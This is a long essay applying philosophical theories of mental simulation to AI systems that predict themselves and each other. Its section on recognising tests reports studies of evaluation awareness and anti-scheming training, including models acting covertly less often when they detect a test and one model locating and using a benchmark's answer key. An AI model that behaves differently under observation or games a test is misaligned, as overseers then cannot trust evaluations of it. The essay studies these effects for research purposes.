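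The combined definition may still include too much. Suppose Napoleon visualised a red apple one night in 1815, and a woman named Angelina saw a red apple yesterday. Napoleon's image meets every condition for simulating Angelina's experience, although he could not have known about her. It also simulates every other sight of a red apple, past or future. The Stanford entry defends this result on two grounds. If images of red apples in general simulate experiences of red apples, it is natural to say the same of each individual image and experience. "Simulation" is also a technical term here, so it needn't match ordinary usage. This defence is reasonable for a theory of mental states, but for prediction it matters whether anyone can use one state to learn about the other, and the combined definition does not require this.

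### Applying the definitions to machines

All these definitions require both states to be mental, because the definitions are part of a theory of mind. If AI systems have no mental states, none of them can simulate another in this sense. Whether they have mental states is disputed, but the answer makes no difference to how well one system predicts another. The other clauses don't depend on this requirement, so we can replace "mental states" with "computational states", meaning the two systems' outputs or the values they compute along the way.

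Replacing mental states with a network's internal values makes similarity harder to define. Mental states can be compared in some natural ways, such as whether two beliefs have the same content and lead to the same conclusions. The thousandth number in some layer of one network has no natural counterpart in another network, so anyone who claims that two networks are in similar states has to specify which values correspond and why.

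The requirement of a shared type of mechanism is harder to adapt to AI systems. Lisa's visual system and Omar's are separate pieces of tissue, but they count as one type because human brains have a common anatomy. For an AI system, it makes more sense to treat the trained network as the mechanism than the chips it runs on. The network includes both its weights and its architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. If the chips were the mechanism, any two networks running on the same kind of chip would have the same type of mechanism, however differently they behaved, and moving a network to another kind of chip would change its mechanism. If the trained network is the mechanism, two copies of the same network clearly have the same type of mechanism. Two networks with the same architecture and different weights could count as one type or two, because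 there is nothing like a common human anatomy to settle the question.

Whether something is a simulation can also depend on which target we have in mind. Herschbach shows this with Oztop and colleagues' 2005 computational model of how the brain guides reaching and grasping. In this model, a planner sends a command to the arm and a copy to a component called the forward model. Real visual feedback arrives slowly, so the forward model predicts the visual information that the movement will produce, and the planner uses the prediction in the meantime. Herschbach argues that the forward model doesn't replicate the arm, because it only represents the effects of moving it, but that its predictions do replicate the signals that the system will compute from real visual feedback. When the system observes someone else's arm, it runs its own planner on a guess at that person's goal, with its own movement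 blocked. Herschbach counts this as replication too.

### The spare heart

Goldman's reply to Dennett assumes that having a process to run is different from having a theory of it. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that on one influential account of tacit knowledge there is no significant difference. Heal imagines a person who has never studied hearts but can predict other people's heartbeats by experimenting on a heart of her own, perhaps a spare one she carries around. To predict the heart rate of a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, she gives the spare heart suitable inputs and sees that it speeds up to 120 beats per minute.

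On the account of tacit knowledge that Davies developed from a suggestion by Gareth Evans, a person who uses a spare heart to predict how other hearts behave has a tacit theory of hearts. A person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its propositions, a separate element in her plays the corresponding causal role in producing her judgements. The spare heart has such elements, including its size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle. Changing one of them would change a group of her predictions and leave the others the same, as changing one axiom of a written theory would. Heal asks what could carry more information about a type of object than an object of that type. The same argument applies to a spare mind, or to a person's own mind when she uses it to predict others, so on this account process-driven simulation is a way of using a theory.

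Philosophers have tried several ways to restore the distinction between simulating and using a theory. Stich and Nichols proposed that a predictor uses a theory only if it is stored outside the system she uses to make her own decisions. Heal points out that someone who consults a spare mind would then be using a theory, while someone who runs her own mind offline would not, and she doesn't see why that difference should matter. By the same test, a company that keeps a second copy of an AI model to predict the first would be using a theory. Davies suggested looking at what the simulator imagines. If she imagines that it is raining, and not that she believes it is raining, her reasoning is about the weather and can't embody a theory about beliefs. Heal replies that the simulator still begins and ends with a judgement about another person's thoughts, and that the pattern connecting the two judgements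 justifies attributing a tacit theory to her.

Heal's own solution is to treat simulation theory as a claim about human abilities and leave brain mechanisms aside. To predict what someone will conclude from several beliefs about bank rates, one has to think about bank rates. The ability to think about other people's thoughts is therefore an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about, not a separate body of knowledge. This avoids the collapse but gives little help in deciding whether two particular mechanisms are alike.

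Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, thinks that the collapse is real and affects every version of simulation theory. People have to study bridges, whereas they learn to understand other people without trying, but Robins argues that this is a difference in how they acquire the knowledge and needn't be a difference in the knowledge itself. She also discusses an assumption that even most simulation theorists accept as a piece of theory, which is that the person being simulated will think much as the predictor would in the same circumstances. People can often take this for granted about one another, but not about two AI systems.

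Heal's argument depends on a generous account of tacit knowledge, on which any working example of a kind of system counts as a theory of that kind. If we accept that account, an AI model's weights are a tacit theory of the model, so saying that a surrogate uses a "theory" of its target explains almost nothing about how it predicts. It is more informative to ask whether the surrogate's success depends on its working like the target.

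### Fisher's analysis

Fisher (2006), in *Does simulation theory really involve simulation?*, defines simulation as using one process to gain knowledge of another. He argues that it differs from other ways of gaining knowledge because it can succeed only by accident unless the simulating process reflects significant aspects of the simulated one.

For example, suppose Anna imagines being in Ben's place after a long walk, finds that she would choose tea, and predicts that he will order it. If tiredness affects them both in the same way, her prediction succeeds because of that likeness. If Ben orders tea only because the café has run out of coffee, she was lucky. Anna could also have asked the waiter what Ben always orders. That might be the most reliable method, but it isn't simulation, because it would work just as well if her decision-making were nothing like Ben's.

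The definition excludes Napoleon's apple because nobody used his mental image to learn about Angelina's experience. It also doesn't refer to mental states, so we can apply it unchanged to machines.

Fisher concludes that simulation theory makes a non-trivial claim only if it holds that mental simulation involves "concretely similar" processes, which we can read as processes that are alike in how they actually run, not only under an abstract description that fits both. The collapse argument shows why a weaker similarity would not be enough. Suppose a theorist works out step by step that Steve wants a banana, thinks the grocer has some, and will therefore decide to go to the grocer. Her steps correspond to his, because a good theory of decisions has to track how decisions unfold. If that correspondence were enough for simulation, theory-theorists could agree that people simulate one another,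 and simulation theory would contain no claim that they deny. Requiring concrete similarity restores the disagreement, because someone who simulates Steve has to reason about bananas and shops much as he does, while the theorist reasons about Steve.

Simulation theory requires a simulator to resemble its target more closely than Fisher's general definition of simulation does. A weather program can reflect significant aspects of a storm through numbers that change as the pressure and wind do, even though the computer and the storm have little in common physically. But if people predicted each other through only this looser kind of likeness, nothing would distinguish their method from using a theory. A claim that one AI system simulates another could refer to either the looser or the closer kind.

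He also concludes that many of simulation theorists' intuitive examples don't involve simulation at all, and he sketches an alternative account that might explain them. *How not to build a hybrid* (2010) makes a related criticism. People who apply a theory of minds still need their other abilities to establish the facts. To find out what another person can see, for instance, we may have to look for ourselves. Our own mechanisms then serve as "fact-finders", and using them this way isn't simulating the other person, even when the same operation takes place in both heads.

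The article gives the example of Otto, a fictional man with amnesia who keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. A friend who knows that she and Otto both learned some fact can predict his answer to a question about it by recalling the fact herself. Her memory and his notebook work differently, and she may know this, but her prediction still succeeds if both of them have the fact right.

The same thing can happen with language models. A model asked how another model will answer a simple factual question can answer the question itself and assume that the other will agree. This usually works if both models are accurate, however different they are inside. Much of the agreement that Chlenski and colleagues measured came from shared accuracy. Such a prediction isn't a simulation by Fisher's definition, because its success doesn't require the two processes to be alike. The method fails when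 the other model gets the answer wrong, unless the predictor makes the same mistake.

### Two mechanisms with the same principles

Heal has another objection to definitions that mention mechanisms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Frank is outside the Central Café, wants a beer and decides to go in. Somebody else imagines being in Frank's position and, in imagination, decides to go in. Suppose the human mind has two decision-making mechanisms, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones, and both follow exactly the same logical principles. By the combined definition, the imagined decision doesn't simulate Frank's, because a different type of mechanism produced it. Anyone who thinks it obviously does simulate Frank's decision has a reason to reject the definition. Heal concluded that a definition of simulation should leave out how the brain implements it.

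Defenders of the combined definition can answer that intuitions about such an odd case are weak, or that intuitions matter little in a scientific theory. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that people probably don't have two mechanisms anyway. A single mechanism would be more economical, and people's real beliefs affect the decisions they imagine, which would be hard to explain if the two systems were isolated. In her 1994 paper, Heal asks whether finding different brain areas active in hypothetical and ordinary reasoning would refute the idea that people run their reasoning offline. She thinks the answer is unclear, because it is very hard to say when two cognitive structures are the same.

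The case may be only hypothetical for people, but it is realistic for AI systems, because developers train new networks all the time and two of them could learn the same algorithm. Suppose two companies each train a network to add numbers, and both networks learn the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column from the right and carrying when needed. Their weights are different, and no unit in one network matches a unit in the other. Like Heal's two mechanisms, they share the same principles but have separate implementations. On the combined definition, neither simulates the other unless we count them as mechanisms of the same type. If we define simulation by the algorithm, either can simulate the other.

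A third network might add by rounding. It turns 47 into 50, adds 38 to get 88, and takes away 3. The answer is again 85, so correct answers can't distinguish the three networks. But suppose a fault makes one of the school-method networks lose the carried 1 and answer 75. The other school-method network could predict this answer if someone removed its carried 1, but the rounding network couldn't be changed in the same way because it has no carried 1. Researchers who can change values inside a network can look for such correspondences.

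Fisher's definition suggests deciding how much likeness is necessary by asking what a successful prediction depends on. Any reliable calculator can predict the first network's answers when it is working properly. Predicting what happens when it loses a carried digit requires a system with the same algorithm. If the network also makes mistakes on a few numbers because of chance features of its weights, a second network with the same algorithm may not make them, so predicting them may require a copy. The likeness needed therefore varies with the question, whereas the combined definition gives a single answer about whether one state simulates another.

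Two AI systems can be alike in at least these respects:

- Outputs: they give the same responses to a stated set of inputs, or assign similar probabilities to the possible responses.
- Algorithm: they reach their outputs through the same intermediate results, which depend on one another in the same way.
- Architecture: their layers and connections have the same arrangement, whatever weights they contain.
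- Weights: every weight has the same value in both.
- Training history: they learned from the same data, perhaps in the same order and from the same random starting numbers, or one learned from the other's outputs.

Two systems with the same architecture and weights run the same algorithm and produce the same outputs, apart from small effects of hardware and chance. Sharing an architecture and training data guarantees much less, as van der Wal and colleagues found with models that differed only in their random seeds.

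## What it means to run a simulation offline

A chess player can predict her opponent's move by working out what she would do in the same position. She makes a decision but doesn't act on it. Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996) describe this process in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They doubted that people predict one another's decisions this way, and wanted to describe the idea precisely enough to test it.

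Suppose a woman wants to know whether a friend will accept a job abroad. On the offline account, she predicts his decision in four steps:

1. She forms pretend beliefs and desires to match his, such as the belief that the job pays well and a strong wish to stay near his parents.
2. She feeds them into her own decision-making mechanism.
3. The mechanism runs as it would on her real beliefs and desires, and reaches a decision to decline.
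4. This decision goes to the part of her mind that predicts behaviour and never reaches the part that controls her actions. She predicts that he will decline.

People may predict each other's conclusions in a similar way. For example, Sven might believe that all Italians like pasta and have just learned that Maria is Italian. An observer who applies their own reasoning to these two beliefs will reach the conclusion that Maria likes pasta. Normally, the observer would then believe this themselves. On the offline account, they attribute the conclusion to Sven instead.

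### Detachment without pretence

Gordon and Goldman described the inputs to an offline mechanism as pretend. Nichols and colleagues think that pretence may be necessary for predicting decisions, but that it isn't part of what "offline" means. A mechanism is offline if it has been detached from its normal function and now serves another. Its inputs, if it has any, must come from an unusual source, but that source needn't be the imagination.

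Their main example comes from the psychologist Paul Harris. Someone has to predict which sentences on a list other English speakers will find ungrammatical. Harris thought she is more likely to read each sentence, notice whether it sounds right to her, and assume other speakers would agree than to rely on stored information about their judgements. She uses her own sense of grammar to make the prediction and doesn't have to pretend anything. Nichols and colleagues found this account quite plausible, although they rejected the offline account of how people predict decisions.

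They also extend the idea to memory. When asked what Bill Clinton would name as the capital of California, most people check their own answer and assume that he knows it too. This counts as offline use of memory because people are using their own store of beliefs to predict someone else's belief. Fisher wouldn't count it as simulation, since the prediction would be just as good if Clinton's memory worked nothing like the predictor's. Detachment alone is therefore a weak requirement, and gives little evidence about whether two processes are alike.

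### Simulation from stored information

Computer scientists use "simulation" in a different sense, which Nichols and colleagues call information-based simulation. To estimate how long a forest fire in Yellowstone would take to reach the surrounding towns, a programmer might write equations for the effects of moisture, wind and tree density, then add the size of the forest and the positions of the towns. The program's predictions depend on information about fires, so they will be wrong if that information is wrong.

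People can probably run models like this in their heads, and hardly anyone denies it. The dispute is over whether people can also take their own decision-making offline. Nichols and colleagues complain that simulation theorists sometimes conflate the two abilities. Goldman, for example, supported the offline theory by citing psychological research on how people imagine events unfolding, but such imagining could just as easily be information-based.

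Nichols and colleagues allow that information in this sense might take the form of connection strengths in a neural network instead of sentences or equations. A network that learned to predict fires from records of past fires would therefore be information-based, even though nobody wrote down a rule for it. The same goes for a network fitted to records of an AI system's responses, at least if it has learned only facts about those responses and doesn't work like the system itself.

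### Testing for reliance on information

If people predict each other from stored information about psychology, gaps and errors in that information should make their predictions worse, whereas if they run their own minds offline, their knowledge of psychology should make no difference. Nichols and colleagues call an ability "cognitively penetrable" if what someone knows about a subject affects how well they perform, and argue that any such ability must rely on information.

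One way to apply this test is to find a quirk of human behaviour that few people know about. Predictors who rely on information should miss it, while those who run their own minds should reproduce it without knowing it exists, unless their minds differ from the target's or they start from the wrong inputs.

The psychologist Ellen Langer seemed to have found such a quirk in 1975. She sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office, letting some buyers choose a ticket and handing one to the others. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, the buyers who had chosen their own asked for more than four times as much. Stich and Nichols described this experiment to students, who predicted no significant difference. Harris and Goldman objected that the students might have imagined the situation wrongly. Each of Langer's buyers had experienced one condition and waited days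 before naming a price, whereas the students heard about both conditions and predicted the result within a minute or two.

Nichols and colleagues accepted the objection and designed a new experiment in two parts. In the first part, 30 people came to judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical. Each got a ticket for a $30 lottery as a reward. Half chose their ticket from three, and the other half were given one. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked what price they would accept to sell it back. In the second part, 77 observers watched a video of an actor going through the same procedure. One group saw him choose a ticket and the other saw him receive one. Both groups predicted his price and his answers about grammar.

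| Average price | Chose a ticket | Received a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| The 30 participants | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Observers' predictions | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| Observers' predictions, leaving out any above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

The difference between the two groups of participants was statistically significant, but neither difference between the groups of observers was. Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers had relied on a folk theory of psychology that doesn't include this effect. On the grammar questions, where Harris's offline account is more plausible, the same observers were right 84% of the time.

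The lottery result is weaker evidence than it looks. After the researchers removed the highest predictions, the observers' averages differed in the right direction, and with groups of about 40, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The effect the observers were supposed to predict is also in some doubt. In *Choice or No Choice*, Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995) tried to reproduce it in four experiments and failed each time. They argued that nobody should use such a poorly understood effect to judge whether people simulate.

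Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that their argument didn't need the effect to be easy to reproduce. Their own participants had shown it, and observers from the same population, who had seen every detail on video, should have predicted it if they were simulating. This reply works if the difference among the 30 participants was real, but even perfect simulators would have had no reason to predict a chance result in a small sample.

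The coffee mug experiment provided better evidence because the predictors and the targets were the same people. One group predicted that they would want an average of $3.73 for the mug if they owned it. When they were given one shortly afterwards, they asked for an average of $5.40. Others, who hadn't made a prediction first, asked for $6.46. Goldman's later explanation, that people imagine owning the mug inaccurately, is still possible. But Nichols, Stich and Leslie had already pointed out that if people can't accurately imagine owning a mug they have just examined, it is hard to see how simulation could be right as often as everyday predictions are.

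### What the test can establish

Heal objected that false beliefs can spoil a prediction even when it comes from an offline simulation. The woman in the earlier example might run the simulation correctly, conclude that her friend will decline the job, and then change her mind because somebody who knows him well expects him to accept. She might start from the wrong inputs because she has a false belief about his religion. Or her anger about something unrelated might affect her reasoning during the simulation.

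Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, accepted that they had been wrong to claim that offline simulation is impenetrable, and that a penetrable prediction might therefore still come from a simulation. Heal in turn accepted the part of the test that says ignorance of psychology can't spoil a simulation that is set up correctly and runs smoothly. She also agreed that stray beliefs were unlikely to explain the results with lottery tickets and mugs.

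Her own explanation was that people can simulate only rational processes. Choosing a ticket is not a good reason to value it more, so on her account an offline simulation won't reproduce the effect. Stich and Nichols objected that this use of "rational" was too loose. In another experiment, 96% of people said that a traveller who misses a flight by five minutes will be more upset than one who misses it by thirty. Being more upset by the narrower miss is no more rational than preferring a ticket one has chosen, yet people predict it easily.

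Stich and Nichols suggested keeping the restriction but leaving out rationality. Some mental mechanisms may respond to real beliefs and desires but not to pretend ones, and only research can establish which. This would explain why people can simulate some decisions and not others. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a simulation theorist can now attribute any systematic error to a mechanism that doesn't respond to pretend inputs. Stich and Nichols proposed testing the theory by looking at brain damage instead. If people use the same mechanism to make decisions and to predict them, damage to it should impair both abilities.

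By then Stich and Nichols also thought that "simulation" had become a useless label that "picks out no natural or theoretically interesting category". It covered, for instance, what they called actual-situation-simulation, in which the predictor puts herself in the target's situation and sees how she reacts. She can predict what someone will get for 123 + 456 + 789 by doing the sum, or how a drug will affect someone by taking it. Harris's grammar example now belonged here too, since the predictor actually reads and judges the sentences. Nobody disputes that people can do this, and it provides no evidence that they can also run their decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires. Stich and Nichols therefore recommended asking which mechanism people use for which prediction, and dropping the question of whether simulation theory is true.

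### Running a copy of an AI system offline

An AI agent acts by writing commands that other software carries out. For example, a bank's customer-service agent might issue a refund by writing a command to the payment system. If engineers connect a copy of the agent to a stand-in for that system, the copy may write the same command, but no money moves. The copy is offline in the philosophers' sense, because its output has lost its normal effect and serves as a prediction of what the agent would do.

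*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes such an arrangement at Nubank, a digital bank. The test agent had the same tool descriptions as the live agent, but any tool that kept a record of changes returned an invented response in the correct format. The agent still chose which tools to use and in what order. A batch of 100 runs took under ten minutes, and the tests revealed failed tool calls and a server configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls. Nubank uses these runs to screen out bad versions before live testing, and doesn't expect them to reproduce live use perfectly.

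Taking a copy offline is simpler than taking a mind offline, because the copy can receive the same text as the target and so doesn't need pretend beliefs. In Stich and Nichols's terms, this is closer to actual-situation-simulation, with the output redirected. The surrounding software does all the redirecting, so the model performs the same calculation on a given text whether its command goes to the payment system or to the stand-in.

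The test by domain knowledge also applies to machines, with Heal's qualification. Suppose an engineer asks a second model whether the bank's agent will refund a customer, and adds the false statement that the agent never refunds more than $50. If the prediction changes, the second model is using information about the agent. But if the engineer adds the same statement to the prompt of a copy of the agent, the copy may also change its response, because its input now differs from the agent's. A cleaner test is to look for a quirk of the agent that no document describes and that the predictor has never seen. A copy should reproduce the quirk automatically, whereas a predictor that relies only on information about the agent is not particularly likely to.

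In machine learning, "offline" also describes training or testing on a fixed record of past data, without new interaction. The replay method of Williams and colleagues is offline in both senses, because it works from recorded conversations and no user receives the new responses. A copy that works for hours with simulated tools is offline only in the philosophers' sense, because it interacts with those tools. Fitting a formula to old records meets only the machine-learning definition, since it does not involve detaching a working mechanism from its normal use. Williams and colleagues found tool use the hardest case to replay, because it may require reconstructing files and databases that have changed since the original conversation.

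### Predictors with no other function

A model trained only to predict a target has no other function, so using it for prediction does not detach it from its usual role. It therefore does not count as a simulation under any definition that requires reusing a process that normally does something else, no matter how closely its workings resemble the target's.

Whether a simulation counts as offline shouldn't matter for prediction. Suppose a company makes two copies of its agent, uses one to serve customers and keeps the other only to predict what the first will do. The second copy is offline if functions belong to the type of network, but not if they belong to individual copies, because predicting is the only function it has ever had. Its predictions are the same either way. Heal's case of two decision mechanisms that follow the same principles supports the same conclusion.

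Reuse is still useful evidence, because a mechanism that normally produces a behaviour must contain whatever is needed to produce it. A model trained only to predict that behaviour might have learned the same process, or shortcuts that work on most inputs. Such a model can still be a simulation by Fisher's definition if its success depends on reflecting how the target works, but somebody has to show that it does.

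### When the target recognises a test

Detaching a copy from its real surroundings can break Goldman's condition about the starting state. The simulated customer may write unnaturally, or the files may be too tidy. If the model recognises these signs and behaves differently, even an exact copy will give a wrong prediction of its behaviour in real use. Some of the model's processes may run only when the situation appears real, as Stich and Nichols suggested about people.

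Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

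Anthropic found a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), the company altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal representations. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These figures show that the model represented the two settings differently, but not how much its behaviour changed.

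Even a moderate change in a model's behaviour when it recognises a test could reverse a conclusion about its safety. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts rates up to 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Running more copies in the same test would only estimate the 5% more precisely.

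Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that some web-research questions came from a benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. A model might misbehave in a simulation because it realises that its actions there have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models read transcripts from 13 benchmarks and from real conversations and coding sessions, and answered questions about whether each was a test. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

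These scores measure what models can do when asked directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that they don't show whether a model recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Even a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the compliance gap, the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on the apparent context, was above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. It also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that the awareness models express in words has limited effect on their behaviour. The effect evidently varies between models and tests, so a tester can't assume that a copy's behaviour is distorted or that it isn't.

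Replaying real conversations removes many signs of an artificial test, but perhaps not all. Li and colleagues found that how much a real conversation looked like a test depended partly on which model had written its responses. Conversations with Claude models looked more like real use, even to models from other companies. Rewriting the last few messages with the model under test didn't remove the difference. Li and colleagues recommend measuring evaluation awareness with real conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. OpenAI can follow a similar rule when it replays conversations with its own older models, but outside testers who rely on public records may not have enough conversations from the right family.

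## Language models that predict themselves and each other

Developers can predict a model's response by having a copy of the model produce it. They can also ask the model what it would do in some situation, which requires it to forecast its response without giving it. The model might do this by running the process it normally uses to respond, without outputting the result, or by relying on facts it has learned about itself. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two methods by comparing a model's forecasts of its own behaviour with other models' forecasts of it.

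### The cross-prediction experiment

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can forecast its own responses better than another model trained on them. In one example, the prompt asks the model to complete a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". The forecasting question quotes this prompt and asks for the second character of the response. If the model continues with "Fuji" when given the prompt alone in a separate conversation, the correct forecast is "u". The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could simply complete the sentence, regardless of the hypothetical wording.

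Other questions asked whether a number the model would give was odd or even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

At first the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them, training them further on a narrower set of examples. One model was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second on the same number and mixture of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's behaviour on six datasets left out of the training, though the properties they predicted were the same as in training. If predictions depended only on the training examples, neither model should have had a consistent advantage.

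The models predicted their own responses more accurately than other models did. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the target was GPT-4o, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points. More training data didn't eliminate the difference. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2% in that run.

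Even the self-trained models were wrong about half the time, whereas a copy of Llama at temperature 0 would get almost every answer right.

Self-prediction training also improved the models' calibration, even though the training examples recorded only the most likely response and not the probabilities of different responses. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated forecast would give a 70% probability that the second letter is "a". On a task of this kind, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's forecast probabilities and the actual ones from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties, but GPT-4o improved on a range of them.

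Binder and colleagues also took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own responses and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of forecasts. This changed how it responded to other prompts too. On prompts where its response had changed, its forecasts matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had relied on a fixed store of facts from the first round of training, its forecasts would have matched the old responses more often. But the second round might have changed the model's stored knowledge along with its behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the model made its forecasts by running its own answering process.

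### What self-simulation would require

If the models were simulating themselves, as Binder and colleagues suggest, the mountain example would involve three steps:

1. As it processes the forecasting question, the model works out the word it would have given in response to the quoted prompt, such as "Fuji".
2. It keeps this word as an intermediate result and doesn't output it.
3. Its later layers work out the second letter of the word, and it outputs "u".

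All three steps have to fit into a single pass through the network, because the model answers without writing anything down. The layers run in a fixed order, so "Fuji" has to form early enough to leave some layers for the spelling. The model also has to reach the same word when the prompt sits inside a longer question, which is again Goldman's condition about the starting state. If the words "Suppose you were asked" shift the model towards "Everest", it will forecast "v" and be wrong, even though it used the right process.

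The first step is plausible because a language model predicts the next token at every position in the text it reads, including the end of the quoted prompt. It may therefore have already computed some of what it needs for the forecast. However, the model would normally respond to the prompt as a user's message, so the word that best continues the quotation may differ from the first word of its actual response.

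Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. A review runs to hundreds of tokens, which a model can't work out in a single pass. But these failures are only weak evidence for self-simulation, since a model relying on stored facts about itself might also find a long response harder to predict.

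The models had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. On one such test, Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. The training also didn't carry over to most related abilities. On a set of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the models improved only on a task much like those in the training. They showed no clear gain in coordinating with copies of themselves, deliberately underperforming or hiding messages in text.

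A model that can call software can run a copy of itself instead of predicting its own behaviour. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were very bad at estimating what they would have decided in a different situation, for instance without some potentially biasing information. The paper instead let each model send the altered case to another instance of itself and read the decision. This kind of simulation works for long responses as well as short ones.

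### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behave differently, so the model trained to predict itself might have done better because it was generally more similar to the target than the other model was. Another model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama just as well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have special access to their own probabilities. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random seeds. They measured each model's preferences both by comparing the probabilities it assigned to two sentences and by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has this special access, its answers should match its own probabilities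 better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The main analysis used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, because easy pairs can't reveal special access. The second experiment asked models to choose between two words to continue a text, with 1,000 items from each of four sources. Two of the sources, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, have no correct continuation, so models can't agree on them just because both are right.

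Being the same model did not help in either experiment. In the first, a model's answers correlated with its own probabilities at 0.25 or less, and about as strongly with those of a version trained from a different seed. Only unrelated models had significantly weaker correlations. Song and colleagues then used regression to account for how similar each pair of models' probabilities were. More similar models predicted each other better, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected from their similarity.

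This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues only questioned the models without fine-tuning them, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. Song and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and uncontrolled similarity might explain the earlier result, but they didn't repeat the experiment to check. Their own comparison was also limited, because the correlations were so low that the models' answers revealed little about any model's probabilities, and because only one model family, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, had versions with different seeds.

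### Later experiments with trained models

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict Qwen's behaviour. They gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. Each model predicted whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen was also better, by 64.0% to 54.1%, at predicting how replacing some of its internal values would affect its output.

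But another of their tasks suggests that the advantage can extend to closely related models. The researchers took patterns from inside Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe which texts produce each pattern. The scores below measure how well the descriptions predicted when a pattern would be active, where 100 is perfect. These patterns were complete internal states, a type that the training hadn't included.

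| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |

The earlier version did as well as the target itself. Models tended to do better the more similar their internal values were to the target's.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it relied on the parameter names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. They turned many such experiments into yes/no questions about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer these questions about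 themselves and about each other. Models trained to predict the other model did as well as those trained to predict themselves. In the researchers' other tests, models trained to predict themselves did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but wasn't trained for the task.

Another model can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models records of their past behaviour and asked them to predict their behaviour on other tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, while those of a different model that read the same records correlated at 0.28. The models didn't predict themselves any better from their own records than from another model's.

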